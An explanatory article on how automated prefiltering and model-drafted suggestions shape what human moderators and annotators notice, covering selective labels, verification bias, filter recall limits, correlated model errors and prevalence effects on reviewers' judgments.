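# How automated prefiltering and model-drafted text shape what human overseers notice

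## How a filtered and pre-drafted review pipeline works

Human oversight of an automated system means that people check its output or decisions and can correct them. One person can check everything when there is little output, but not at the scale of a social network or a popular chatbot. Organisations therefore use one program to select which items the reviewer sees, and often another to draft an answer for the reviewer to approve or change. Social networks moderate posts this way, AI companies label training data this way, and AI developers check their own models' writing in similar ways.

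How far the person at the end of the pipeline provides a second opinion depends on which items the software left out and what it wrote next to the ones it let through.

### One item, from pool to record

Suppose a chatbot tells a user it is safe to double the dose of a common painkiller. That answer joins a pool with everything else the chatbot wrote that day, most of it harmless. The share of items in the pool that have the property someone is looking for, here harmful advice, is called the prevalence.

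A software filter then scores every item to decide which ones a human will review. The filter is usually a classifier, a model that estimates how likely an item is to break a rule. If the painkiller answer scores below the operator's threshold, no reviewer sees it and nobody records whether it was harmful. Statisticians call this problem selective labels, meaning that the correct label is known only for items that an earlier decision selected.

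If the answer scores above the threshold, it enters the queue, the set of items that reach reviewers. A model may attach a suggestion or a draft before a reviewer opens the answer. A suggestion is a proposed label or verdict, such as "harmful: medical advice". A draft is running text, such as an explanation of what is wrong with the answer or a safer reply to send instead. A reviewer can accept or reject a suggestion with one click, but has to read a draft and can change some parts while keeping the rest.

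The reviewer is anyone who checks, corrects or approves the item, such as a moderator, annotator, rater, translator or doctor. Reviewers may get more than the item and the model's answer. For example, Meta's *How review teams work* describes extra notes on words that are a slur in one context and self-empowering in another.

The reviewer's decision goes into a record. The organisation can act on the record by deleting a post or blocking an answer. It can also use the record to measure how often its models are right, or to train new ones, in which case the decisions serve as reference labels, the labels that count as correct. A mistaken reference label affects every model later trained or scored with it, whereas a mistaken deletion affects one user, who may be able to appeal. Organisations often use the same record for both purposes. For example, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, feeds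 each decision by its reviewers back into the training of its enforcement technology.

A common variant, confidence-based routing, merges the filter and the suggestion. A model answers every item, the organisation accepts the answers in which the model is confident, and reviewers get the cases on which it was least sure. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), a paper on labelling historical documents, describes this as the dominant way to combine human annotators with large language models (LLMs).

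### Three pipelines

Content moderation has the longest history with this design. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (Halevy, Canton-Ferrer and colleagues, 2020) describes it as researchers at Facebook knew it. Classifiers inspect posts as they arrive. The system may remove a post at once if the classifier has very high confidence that it breaks the rules, while doubtful posts and those that users report go to trained reviewers for a final decision. The classifiers were meant to flag too many posts, because reviewers would sort through them afterwards.

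Meta disclosed in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that LLMs were removing some items from the review queue after classifying them, with high confidence, as breaking no rule. The stated aim was to free reviewers for posts more likely to be violations. By 2026 LLMs had replaced half of all human review requests at the company, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. The filter therefore removes both plain violations and many posts that look plainly innocent before a person sees them.

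*SAM 3* (2025) describes a data annotation pipeline in unusual detail. SAM 3 is an image model that finds and outlines every object matching a short phrase, such as "striped cat". One model proposed phrases for each training image, and another drew candidate outlines. Annotators accepted or rejected the outlines, then checked separately for objects that had no outline. Images that failed this second check went to people who added, removed or redrew outlines by hand.

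That second check deals with omissions, which are things that belong in the record but that neither the model nor the reviewer put there. A reviewer who judges only the outlines on the screen has no prompt to think about the cat that the model missed.

The SAM 3 team first collected 4.3 million image-phrase pairs with human checkers, then used the checkers' verdicts to train AI verifiers. The verifiers took over much of both checks, and people moved to the hardest cases.

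*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in checking the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's chatbot. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected evidence and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and discarded badly formatted runs. They used the most common verdict as the AI's rating and the share of runs that agreed with it as the AI's confidence. The 280 sentences with a confidence of 0.62 or lower went to human raters. Depending on the version of the experiment, the raters worked alone, saw the evidence the AI had found, or also saw its reasoning and verdict.

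### Why organisations build them

The obvious reason for filtering is volume. Facebook and Instagram users produce hundreds of billions of pieces of content in a quarter, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the European Union in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them automatically and without human review, Social Media Today (2026) reported. If its 3,738 moderators for the region had made all those removals themselves, each would have handled about 28,000 in six months, in addition to inspecting the uploads they left up.

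Teams may weigh reviewers' time against label quality when deciding whether to show them a model's labels. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (Langner, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025) describes one such decision. The team wanted people to verify an LLM's labels for the emotions that Polish texts evoke. Two annotators first corrected the model's labels on 40 text fragments. When the team hid the labels and asked for judgments from scratch, agreement fell only slightly but the work took about 50% longer, and the team went back to showing the labels. With so few annotators and fragments, this is thin evidence about quality, but it fairly illustrates how teams make such choices.

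Model-drafted suggestions do not reliably save time. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of subjective labelling tasks, people who reviewed LLM suggestions one at a time were no faster than people without them. *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (2025) found only a small time saving per sentence on FrameNet annotation, which labels the type of situation a sentence describes and the role of each participant. Annotators accepted 6.61% of the machine's annotations in full and rejected 19.68% entirely. If most suggestions need repair, checking them takes almost as long as starting from scratch. The large savings seem to come from removing people from a step altogether. In the SAM 3 project, output roughly doubled once models did the verifying.

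A third motive for filtering is to limit reviewers' exposure to harmful material. Meta has relied on thousands of outside contractors for moderation, in jobs that can expose them to such content, according to The Star's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI* (2026). Meta (2026) lists repetitive reviews of graphic content among the tasks better suited to technology, and plans to rely less on these contractors. Unlike the other two motives, this one is meant to spare people from looking at the material, so any later check on what the filter removed brings back some of that exposure.

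### What the model's answer can do to a judgment

An independent judgment is one that a person makes before seeing the model's answer. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels attributes of speakers in several languages, collected independent judgments by having annotators record their own before they saw the model's output.

Anchoring can occur when reviewers see the model's draft before forming their own judgment. Anchoring is the pull of a first value or answer on a later judgment, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. It does not reduce accuracy when the anchor is right. Over-reliance is a narrower term for cases in which a person follows the model when it is wrong and would have done better alone. To establish over-reliance, a researcher needs to know what people do without the model, which usually requires a comparison group.

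What a researcher can count directly is how reviewers treat right and wrong suggestions. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, built an experiment for this. Participants saw a table of greenhouse gas emissions from a company report and, above it, a figure that was correct "according to the AI", with the question "Is this correct?" The researchers had planted the figures themselves and knew which were wrong. Four outcomes are possible:

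| | Suggestion is right | Suggestion is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepts it | Correct decision | Undercorrection |
| Reviewer rejects it | Overcorrection | Correct decision |

The undercorrection rate is the share of wrong suggestions that reviewers accept, and the overcorrection rate is the share of right suggestions that they reject. Undercorrection does not prove over-reliance, because a participant who misunderstands the accounting rules may accept a wrong figure that they would have picked without help.

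These problems grow when the work is hard to check. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI systems on work too large or too difficult for them to check unaided. One method gives the reviewer an AI critic that points out flaws, and another has two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. Jain and colleagues prefer the term "amplified oversight" when the problem is difficulty, because "scalable" can also refer to quantity.

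### Accuracy and independent information

Any such pipeline should be judged on whether the final decision is more accurate than it would have been otherwise, and whether it still contains information that the machine lacked. People easily confuse these two tests, but a pipeline can pass one and fail the other.

If a reviewer who is right 80% of the time alone approves every suggestion from a model that is right 90% of the time, the final decisions will be right 90% of the time. That is better than the reviewer would do alone, but the organisation would get the same results without the reviewer.

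*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) offers a way to write this down. Let *v* stand for the value of the decisions that some body of information makes possible, *A* for the AI's information and *H* for the human's. The marginal value of the AI to a human is then

*v*(*A* | *H*) = *v*(*A*, *H*) − *v*(*H*),

that is, what both together are worth minus what the human's information is worth alone. A model can get better on its own and add nothing for a given expert, if it has improved only at things the expert already knew.

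For oversight, the useful quantity is the reverse, *v*(*H* | *A*) = *v*(*A*, *H*) − *v*(*A*), which is what the human adds to the machine. Here *H* is the judgment that the reviewer records. This quantity is zero for the reviewer who approves everything, even if they privately doubted the painkiller answer, because they accepted the suggestion and never recorded the doubt.

Human reviewers can improve a pipeline's accuracy even when they are less accurate than the AI overall, as they did in the DeepMind experiment. Across all the sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and the majority vote of unaided human raters was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI had low confidence, the humans were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the human verdicts for those sentences and the AI verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

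*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) found in an experiment with crowdworkers that an AI model improved people's decisions more when it provided more information they did not already have.

*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, November 2026) relays complaints that Meta employees made to the Guardian. They said that the company's AI systems missed nuance, particularly outside English, and took down posts that should have stayed up. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations. Both accounts may well be true, because average accuracy can improve while the systems get worse at the cases the employees were describing, in which a person knows something that the system does not.

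Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) explains that before deploying each system, the company compares its decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. This comparison is most informative about the system's accuracy if the reviewers decided without seeing its answer.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical pipeline, the painkiller answer is one of 10,000 chatbot outputs, 200 of which are harmful. The filter flags 500 outputs for review, including 160 of the harmful ones. Before a reviewer opens each flagged output, a model attaches a suggestion, "harmful" or "harmless". The suggestion is correct for 136 of the 160 harmful outputs in the queue.

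These numbers are fictitious. The operator of a real pipeline would not normally know the total of 200, because reviewers see only the 500 outputs that the filter flagged.

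## What an automated filter keeps out of human view

In the invented pipeline, 160 of the 500 items the filter flags are harmful, so its precision is 32%. It flags 160 of the 200 harmful items, so its recall is 80%. The other 40 harmful items are among the 9,500 outputs that no reviewer opens. They make up 0.42% of those outputs, which is the filter's false omission rate.

Someone who read unflagged outputs at random would go through about 240, on average, before finding a harmful one. These outputs would look safe, even though they contain a fifth of the harmful advice the chatbot gave that day.

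### The ceiling on what reviewers can find

Let *s* be the filter's recall and *r* the reviewer's recall within the queue, meaning the share of harmful queued items that the reviewer marks as harmful. A harmful output enters the record as harmful only if the filter flags it and the reviewer then recognises it, so

total recall = *s* × *r*.

The formula is exact whether or not the two kinds of miss are independent, because *r* counts only harmful items that the filter let through.

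If the filter sends 160 of 200 harmful outputs to the queue, a reviewer who recognises 90% of those finds 144, or 72% of the total. Even a perfect reviewer finds only 160, or 80%, because the other 40 never reach the queue. Training and clearer guidelines can raise *r*, the share of harmful outputs in the queue that the reviewer recognises, but only a change to the filter can raise *s*, the share of all harmful outputs that reach the queue. Lowering the filter's threshold would bring in some of the 40 along with many more harmless outputs, and that change in the queue may affect how reviewers pay attention.

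The operator can measure *r* from the queue alone. An experienced colleague re-reads a sample of the 500 outputs, including some that the first reviewer passed as harmless, and counts the harmful ones that the first reviewer missed. Measuring *s* requires the total number of harmful outputs, including those outside the queue. If the unflagged pile held 400 harmful outputs instead of 40, the filter's recall would be 160/560, or 29%, but the queue would contain the same 500 outputs and the same 160 harmful ones. The filter's precision would still be 32%, and the operator could not detect the difference by reviewing the queue, however carefully.

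The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated moderation. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, showed that a filter can be highly accurate and still miss most toxic comments. They ran a crude ten-keyword filter on 1.7 million news-site comments that people had already labelled, 5.9% of them as toxic. The filter's accuracy, the share of all comments it classified correctly, was nearly 95%. Its precision was 58% and its recall 33%, so it missed two thirds of the toxic comments. Accuracy tends to be high when what the filter looks for is rare, because leaving everything else unflagged counts as correct. In the painkiller pipeline, the filter is 96.2% accurate, while one that flagged nothing would be 98% accurate.

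Wei and colleagues argue that platforms should report precision and recall separately. Precision is easy to measure, since people only have to label a sample of what the filter flagged. To measure recall, people must also label content that the filter left alone, where violations may be as rare as one in a thousand.

### Selective labels and verification bias

The name "selective labels" comes from work on courts. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) uses the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant will return for trial only if the judge releases that defendant. Anyone testing whether a model predicts better than judges therefore has outcomes only for defendants whom judges released. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) makes the general point that the evaluation data come from the same decision system one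 is trying to improve.

Missing labels are easier to recover in a review queue than in a court. Nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court, but a person could still read a chatbot answer that the filter didn't flag. These answers go unlabeled because reviewing them costs money and can expose reviewers to graphic material.

Statisticians can sometimes correct for selection by giving extra weight to the rare selected cases that resemble the unselected ones. This works only if every kind of case has some chance of selection, a condition called positivity. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) describes how the condition fails at a child-abuse hotline, where call workers decide which reports lead to a home visit. If they consistently turn away one kind of report, the agency has no outcomes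 for those reports and nothing to reweight. A filter with a fixed threshold violates positivity by design, because nothing below the threshold can be reviewed unless it reaches a reviewer another way.

Selection can also depend on unrecorded information. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) considers a judge who has seen information missing from the data. The data may then only narrow the answer to a range, and a single estimate requires assuming that selection was effectively random once the recorded facts are taken into account. Moderation logs can have this problem even after the filter has run. *Venire* (2024), which describes a panel-review system for community moderators, points out that moderators choose which queued cases to decide, and that this choice could degrade a model trained on their logs.

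Medicine met the same difficulty earlier, under the name verification bias. Doctors usually order a biopsy only after a worrying test result, so they know little about disease among patients whose test looked normal. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a worked example with 500 patients:

| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Disease found |
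|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among biopsied patients, the scan seems to catch 50 of 55 cases, a sensitivity (recall) of 91%. But doctors biopsied three quarters of the patients with abnormal scans and only a tenth of those with normal scans. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a standard correction in 1983, which assumes that patients without a biopsy have the disease as often as biopsied patients with the same scan result. That gives about 67 cases among the 100 abnormal scans and 50 among the 400 normal ones, so the scan catches about 67 of 117 cases, or 57%.

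In the terms of a review pipeline, the correction is

*s* = *N*₁*π*₁ / (*N*₁*π*₁ + *N*₂*π*₂),

where *N*₁ and *N*₂ are the numbers of flagged and unflagged items, *π*₁ is the precision and *π*₂ the false omission rate. If nobody has read any unflagged items, there is no estimate of *π*₂ and the formula gives no answer.

When people check only a few of the cases a filter removed, chance can greatly change the result. In the scan example, finding four diseased patients among the 40 instead of five would raise the corrected sensitivity from 57% to 63%. Finding one would raise it to 87%, and finding none would raise it to 100%. Cronin and Vickers found a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because no misses were observed. One miss would have cut that figure to 70%.

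The filter's precision can still be estimated without bias from the queue, provided that the operator excludes items that arrived for other reasons, such as user reports. Precision is a predictive value, and *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that a test's predictive values stay unbiased if the decision to verify depended only on the test result.

### A filter retrained on its own queue

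So far the filter has stood still. In practice operators retrain filters, often on reviewers' decisions, as Meta does with its enforcement technology.

Suppose most of the 40 missed outputs give dangerous dosage advice in a friendly tone, without alarming words. The filter scores them low, so no reviewer opens them and they get no labels. The operator then retrains the filter on the 500 reviewed outputs. The new version can learn to tell the 160 harmful ones from the 340 false alarms, which will probably improve its precision. But it has little to learn the missed pattern from, because few or none of the reviewed outputs are friendly dosage advice labelled as harmful. If the operator also adds unreviewed outputs to the training data as harmless, the 40 are mislabelled, and training pushes the scores of similar outputs down further.

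Testing on the same record hides the damage, because every harmful output with a label is one that the old filter flagged. The old filter's measured recall is therefore 100%. Catching friendly dosage advice would not raise a new filter's score, because the test set contains no such cases. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) describes both effects in software that recommends products or films. Users give feedback only on what the software shows them. Adding that feedback to the training data makes the data less representative, and adding it to the test data biases the evaluation.

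Computer scientists call learning from this kind of feedback the "apple tasting" problem. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) traces the name to a toy example from the 1990s in which a learner in a packaging plant must spot bad apples by sight but finds out whether it was right only about the apples it tastes. Fraud detection is similar because a bank gets immediate information about a suspicious transaction only by investigating it.

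In theory, a learner can do better than the loop suggests. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) analyses a version in which the learner also picks the order in which it considers the apples. It assumes that some rule within a known set classifies every apple correctly, and examines how many mistakes the best possible learner makes over *n* apples. Depending on the set of rules, the number stays bounded, grows at most logarithmically, grows roughly as √*n*, or grows in proportion to *n*. In all but the last case, the mistake rate falls towards zero. But the learner gets a label only by tasting, so a good learner must sometimes taste an apple just for the information. A filter that flags only what already looks dangerous gathers such information only by accident, if at all.

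Real platforms also get labels from other sources. Users report posts, and Facebook estimates how common violations are by labeling a sample of the content that people see. Reports catch what the filter missed when users notice it and object. They would catch a slur more readily than the painkiller answer, because a user who believed the advice would have no reason to complain.

### Which cases go missing

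If the filter's 40 misses were a random draw from the 200 harmful outputs, the 160 in the queue would be representative of all 200. The operator would underestimate the amount of harmful advice but would have the right idea of what it looked like. If the misses are systematic, whole kinds of harm can be rare or absent in the queue, and reviewers get the wrong idea of which harms occur.

Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, used a small language model to flag fully remote jobs among 35,618 LinkedIn postings. About 95% of its flags were right according to the text of the posting, so a researcher who checked only flagged postings would have found few errors. Yet the model missed 55% of the postings that employers had marked as remote.

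The model tended to catch short postings that announced remote work near the top and to miss long ones that mentioned it once further down. Long postings were more often for better-paid jobs, and the missed remote jobs paid about 8% more than comparable ones the model caught. As a result, the estimated pay premium for remote work was about 9% using the model's labels and about 15% after correction. When Farahat kept the number of misses the same but reassigned them at random among similar remote jobs, about two thirds of the error disappeared. A larger sample would not have helped, because the model would have missed the same kinds of posting.

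The 55% figure treats the employer's tick-box as the truth, but only about 27% of the missed postings described the job as remote in their text. Around half didn't mention where the work took place, so a careful human reading the same text would have missed those too.

Reading only the flagged postings showed that 86% of the flags that contradicted the employer's tick-box were right according to the text, so much of the model's apparent error was in the benchmark. It could not show how many postings the model had missed, what they had in common or how to catch them. To find out, Farahat audited 650 postings from both the flagged and unflagged groups. A person and a language model read them with the salaries hidden. Many missed postings gave their location simply as "United States", and 98.6% of postings with that location were remote by the employer's account. A rule that flagged these too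 raised recall from 45% to 72%.

The postings also show why a low false omission rate is weak reassurance. Farahat divided them into ten groups by how likely the model was to flag them. The table sets the two extreme groups, scored against the employers' tick-boxes, beside the painkiller pipeline and the keyword filter:

| Filter | Prevalence in the pool | Precision | Recall | False omission rate |
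|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented painkiller pipeline | 2% | 32% | 80% | 0.42% |
| Keyword filter for toxic comments | 5.9% | 58% | 33% | 4.1% |
| Remote-job label, where remote jobs are rarest | 1.7% | 62% | 27% | 1.2% |
| Remote-job label, where remote jobs are commonest | 39% | 93% | 47% | 26% |

In the group where remote jobs were rarest, the model missed 44 of 60, yet almost 99% of the items it left unflagged were not remote jobs. Its recall was better in the group where remote jobs were most common, but its false omission rate (the share of unflagged items that were remote jobs) was more than twenty times as high. This rate depends heavily on prevalence, so an operator who hears that "only 1% of unflagged items are bad" also needs to know how many bad items there were to begin with.

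### Blind spots that two models share

The model that writes the suggestions or drafts works only on items in the review queue, so it cannot recover what the filter missed. It may also be weak on the same kinds of item. If friendly dosage advice usually scores just below the filter's threshold, a few examples will score just above it, and a similar model may well label those "harmless". The reviewer then sees few such cases, and those come with a wrong suggestion.

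Language models tend to make similar errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among the wrong answers. Errors were more alike among models from the same company, and also among more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, but it is still much higher among the models than among humans.

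An operator might hope to find the filter's misses by running a second model over the unflagged pile. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for what would still slip through. If the two models miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the harmful items, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, both miss

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

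If two models each miss 20% of harmful outputs and err independently, the formula gives a 4% chance that both miss the same one, or 8 of the 200 harmful outputs. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, the chance rises to almost 10%, or about 20 outputs.

Gorbett and colleagues measured the 0.36 correlation in pairs of models from the same family that judged the same factual claims. They read the verdicts from the models' internal activity, using simple classifiers called probes, rather than from written answers. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another type of probe. Each model's error rate mattered at least as much as the similarity of the errors, so a different supplier's model is a poor choice for the second check if it is less accurate.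 All of these experiments used factual claims, quizzes, CVs or forecasts, so the overlap between a harm filter and the model that drafts its suggestions could be larger or smaller.

### The case for filtering

Without a filter, a team that could read 500 outputs a day would have to pick them at random and would find about 10 harmful ones. With the filter, it can find up to 160. The team would have to read 8,000 random outputs to find that many without it. Despite its blind spots, the filter is clearly worth having for a team with a fixed budget that wants to remove as much harmful advice as possible.

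An older study of image labels found a smaller advantage from filtering. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) searched for wrong labels in ImageNet, a collection of photographs that researchers long used to compare image classifiers. An algorithm flagged 5,440 of the 50,000 labels in the validation set as suspicious, and crowdworkers confirmed that 2,916 were wrong, about 6% of the set. Experts then reviewed 1,934 images, including some the algorithm had not flagged, which many audits leave unchecked. They judged 41.4% of the flagged labels and 16.0% of the unflagged ones to be wrong, so a flagged image was 2.6 times as likely to be mislabelled.

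The algorithm left 89% of the images unflagged. When Northcutt and colleagues included the errors among those images, their estimate of the error rate for the whole set rose from 6% to nearly 20%. By the experts' percentages, the flagged images held only about a quarter of all the errors. The algorithm did better on clear-cut mistakes, where the label it suggested instead was correct. These made up 17.7% of flagged images and 3.2% of unflagged ones. Many of the errors it missed were photographs that fitted more than one label. Northcutt and colleagues still recommend reviewing flagged images first when the budget is limited. That is good advice for correcting labels, but counting errors only in the flagged images underestimated the total by a factor of about three.

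More review also brings diminishing returns. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, model confidence-based routing, in which people review only the items whose scores fall between two thresholds. In their simulations, the first few reviews improved precision sharply, while recall rose more gradually as people reviewed more of the doubtful cases. Using scores from a real record-matching system, they projected very good results with people reviewing fewer than 3% of the pairs.

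Two assumptions make those results optimistic. The first is that reviewers never err, so *r* equals 1 and total recall depends only on the software's automatic decisions. Muric and Minton acknowledge this as a limitation and say they chose it to keep the effect of the thresholds clear. The second is that the scores are accurate probabilities. They could not check this for the real system because they had no true labels. Under this assumption, the expected number of misses is the sum of the scores below the lower threshold. If a classifier gives a score of 0.01 to 1,000 outputs of a kind that is always harmful, the calculation counts 10 misses instead of 1,000.

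## How a filtered queue changes what moderators and other reviewers look for

In the invented pipeline, harmful advice makes up 2% of the chatbot's outputs but 32% of the queue. People judge each item partly against the others they have seen, so the mix of items in the queue can change their verdict on a borderline answer.

### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to describe yes-or-no judgments, separates two causes of error. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell harmful items from harmless ones. The threshold, also called the criterion, is how much evidence the person needs before answering "harmful". A reviewer who starts requiring more evidence will miss more harm and raise fewer false alarms, even if their sensitivity stays the same.

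The standard model assumes that each item leaves the reviewer with an impression of how harmful it is. Impressions of harmful items follow one bell curve and impressions of harmless items another, centred lower, and the two overlap. The reviewer answers "harmful" whenever the impression exceeds the threshold. Let *H* be the reviewer's recall within the queue, and *F* the share of harmless items that the reviewer wrongly marks as harmful. Then sensitivity *d′* and criterion *c* are

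*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. A positive *c* means a conservative reviewer, who is reluctant to answer "harmful", and a negative *c* means a liberal one. For a reviewer with a sensitivity of 2, three different thresholds would have these results in the queue of 500:

| Threshold | Harmful outputs caught, of 160 | False alarms, of 340 |
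|---|---|---|
| Liberal (*c* = −0.5) | 149 | 105 |
| Neutral (*c* = 0) | 135 | 54 |
| Conservative (*c* = 0.5) | 111 | 23 |

A reviewer trying to minimize errors should need stronger evidence to flag an item when harmful items are rare, because most flags would otherwise be false alarms. With a sensitivity of 2, such a reviewer would catch about 73% of harmful items when 32% of all items are harmful, but only about 17% when 2% are. This calculation assumes that missing a piece of dangerous advice is no worse than raising a false alarm. Most operators would disagree, but reviewers may still become more reluctant to flag items as harmful ones become rarer.

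### Why people miss rare targets

The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues showed in 2005 that people searching displays for a target are more likely to miss it when targets are rare. They missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, which gives these figures, lists later experiments that found the same effect with letters, driving hazards, baggage scans, skin lesions and mammograms. In a simulated baggage check, misses rose considerably when the share of bags with a gun or knife fell from 50% to 2%. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) attributed this mainly to a more conservative threshold.

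People tend to give up a search sooner when targets are rare, according to *How one block of trials influences the next*. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials, and traced most misses of rare targets to wandering thoughts. Even trained radiologists and airport screeners miss more targets when targets are rare, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes this effect as hard to reduce.

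This problem may still arise in a queue where a third of the items are harmful, because one kind of harm can be rare within it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a search game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the targets from kinds that appeared more than 1% of the time, and 27% of those from kinds that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If the rare items were also harder to recognise, frequency explains only part of that gap.

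Because the filter scores the friendly dosage advice low, that advice could become one of the rare kinds of harm in the queue. In a queue of 500 items a day, a kind of harm that makes up 0.15% of items appears about three times in four days. If people read text the way the players searched, reviewers who are busy finding other harm may overlook even the few examples that reach them.

### When the category itself moves

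Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found what looks like the opposite effect. They showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. For some students, 50% of the dots came from the blue half of the range throughout. For the others, that share fell in steps to 6% after the first 200 dots. By the end, the students who saw few blue dots had widened their category of blue to include dots they had earlier called not blue.

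Telling students in advance that blue dots would become rare did not prevent this, and neither did instructions to stay consistent, even with a $10 bonus for the five most consistent people. The same thing happened when people judged whether faces were threatening, and when they played members of an ethics board and read 240 research proposals. As unethical proposals became rare, participants began to reject ambiguous ones that they would have approved earlier. The ethics board experiment is the closest of these to content moderation because participants were applying a norm to text.

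A filter raises the share of violations among the items a reviewer sees, so the most relevant experiment is one in which Levari and colleagues made blue dots more common instead of rarer. When the share of blue dots rose from 6% to 50%, students became less likely to call the in-between dots blue. By analogy, a reviewer who reads one dangerous answer after another may pass a mildly dangerous one that would have alarmed someone reading outputs at random. The experiment had only 22 participants, though, and unlike moderators, they had no written rules to go back to.

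### Feedback and the direction of the shift

When targets become rare, people in search experiments say yes to fewer ambiguous items, while people in Levari's experiments say yes to more. Lyu and colleagues suspected that feedback made the difference. They had online participants judge blue and purple dots in two long runs, one with feedback after every answer and one without. In each run, the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% after the first 200 dots. The 51 participants in the analysis became less willing to call a dot blue when they had feedback and more willing when they did not. Their ability to tell the colors apart hardly changed.

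Lyu and colleagues explain this by what people are able to keep track of. Without feedback, people notice that they are saying yes less often than before and compensate by saying it more. With feedback, they notice that more and more of their mistakes are false alarms, and they say yes less. When targets are common, people in search tasks usually become more liberal, as *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* notes. Together with Levari's reversed experiment, that gives four predictions:

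| Change in the queue | Regular feedback on errors | No feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Violations become rarer | More misses, fewer false alarms | Milder items start to count as violations |
| Violations become more common | Fewer misses, more false alarms | Milder items start to pass |

Much moderation work seems closer to the right-hand column. Whether a bag contains a gun is a matter of fact, but what counts as hostility or hate speech under a forum's rules can shift. Moderators may also hear little about their mistakes. A moderator of r/ChangeMyView, a debating forum on Reddit, told the *Venire* team that when one moderator decides a case, "very rarely are the other moderators going to even be aware of it". The left-hand column probably fits a paid reviewer who gets frequent audit results, or one who scans long videos for a glimpse of a weapon.

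Feedback can also affect judgments after it stops. In a version of Lyu's experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes, participants who first worked with feedback stayed conservative once it ended, and their category did not widen. A moderator's training might therefore influence their threshold for some time afterwards.

Real filters change which kinds of posts reviewers see, as well as the share that are violations. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers as the first line of moderation on almost all major platforms, while people mostly handle edge cases and appeals and label training data. If software removes the worst posts, borderline posts become the worst that a reviewer sees, and may start to look like clear violations. If it also clears the plainly innocent posts, the reviewer loses the contrast that made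 borderline posts look bad. The dot experiments never removed both extremes at once, so they don't show which effect would be stronger.

### How a post reaches a moderator

Posts reach the queue mainly through classifier scores and user reports. Halevy and colleagues explain that social networks may also review a post again once it has attracted a lot of attention, because comments calling it a hoax are useful evidence and a popular post can do more harm.

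A moderator who handles user reports may see far fewer violations per hundred items than one who handles posts flagged by a classifier. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a study of software that rewrites hateful text to protect moderators, quotes the 2024 transparency report of the social network X. Users reported hate speech 66.9 million times, and X removed a little over two million posts for it, or roughly one for every 30 reports. The share of reported posts that broke the rules was probably higher than that, because several people may report the same post.

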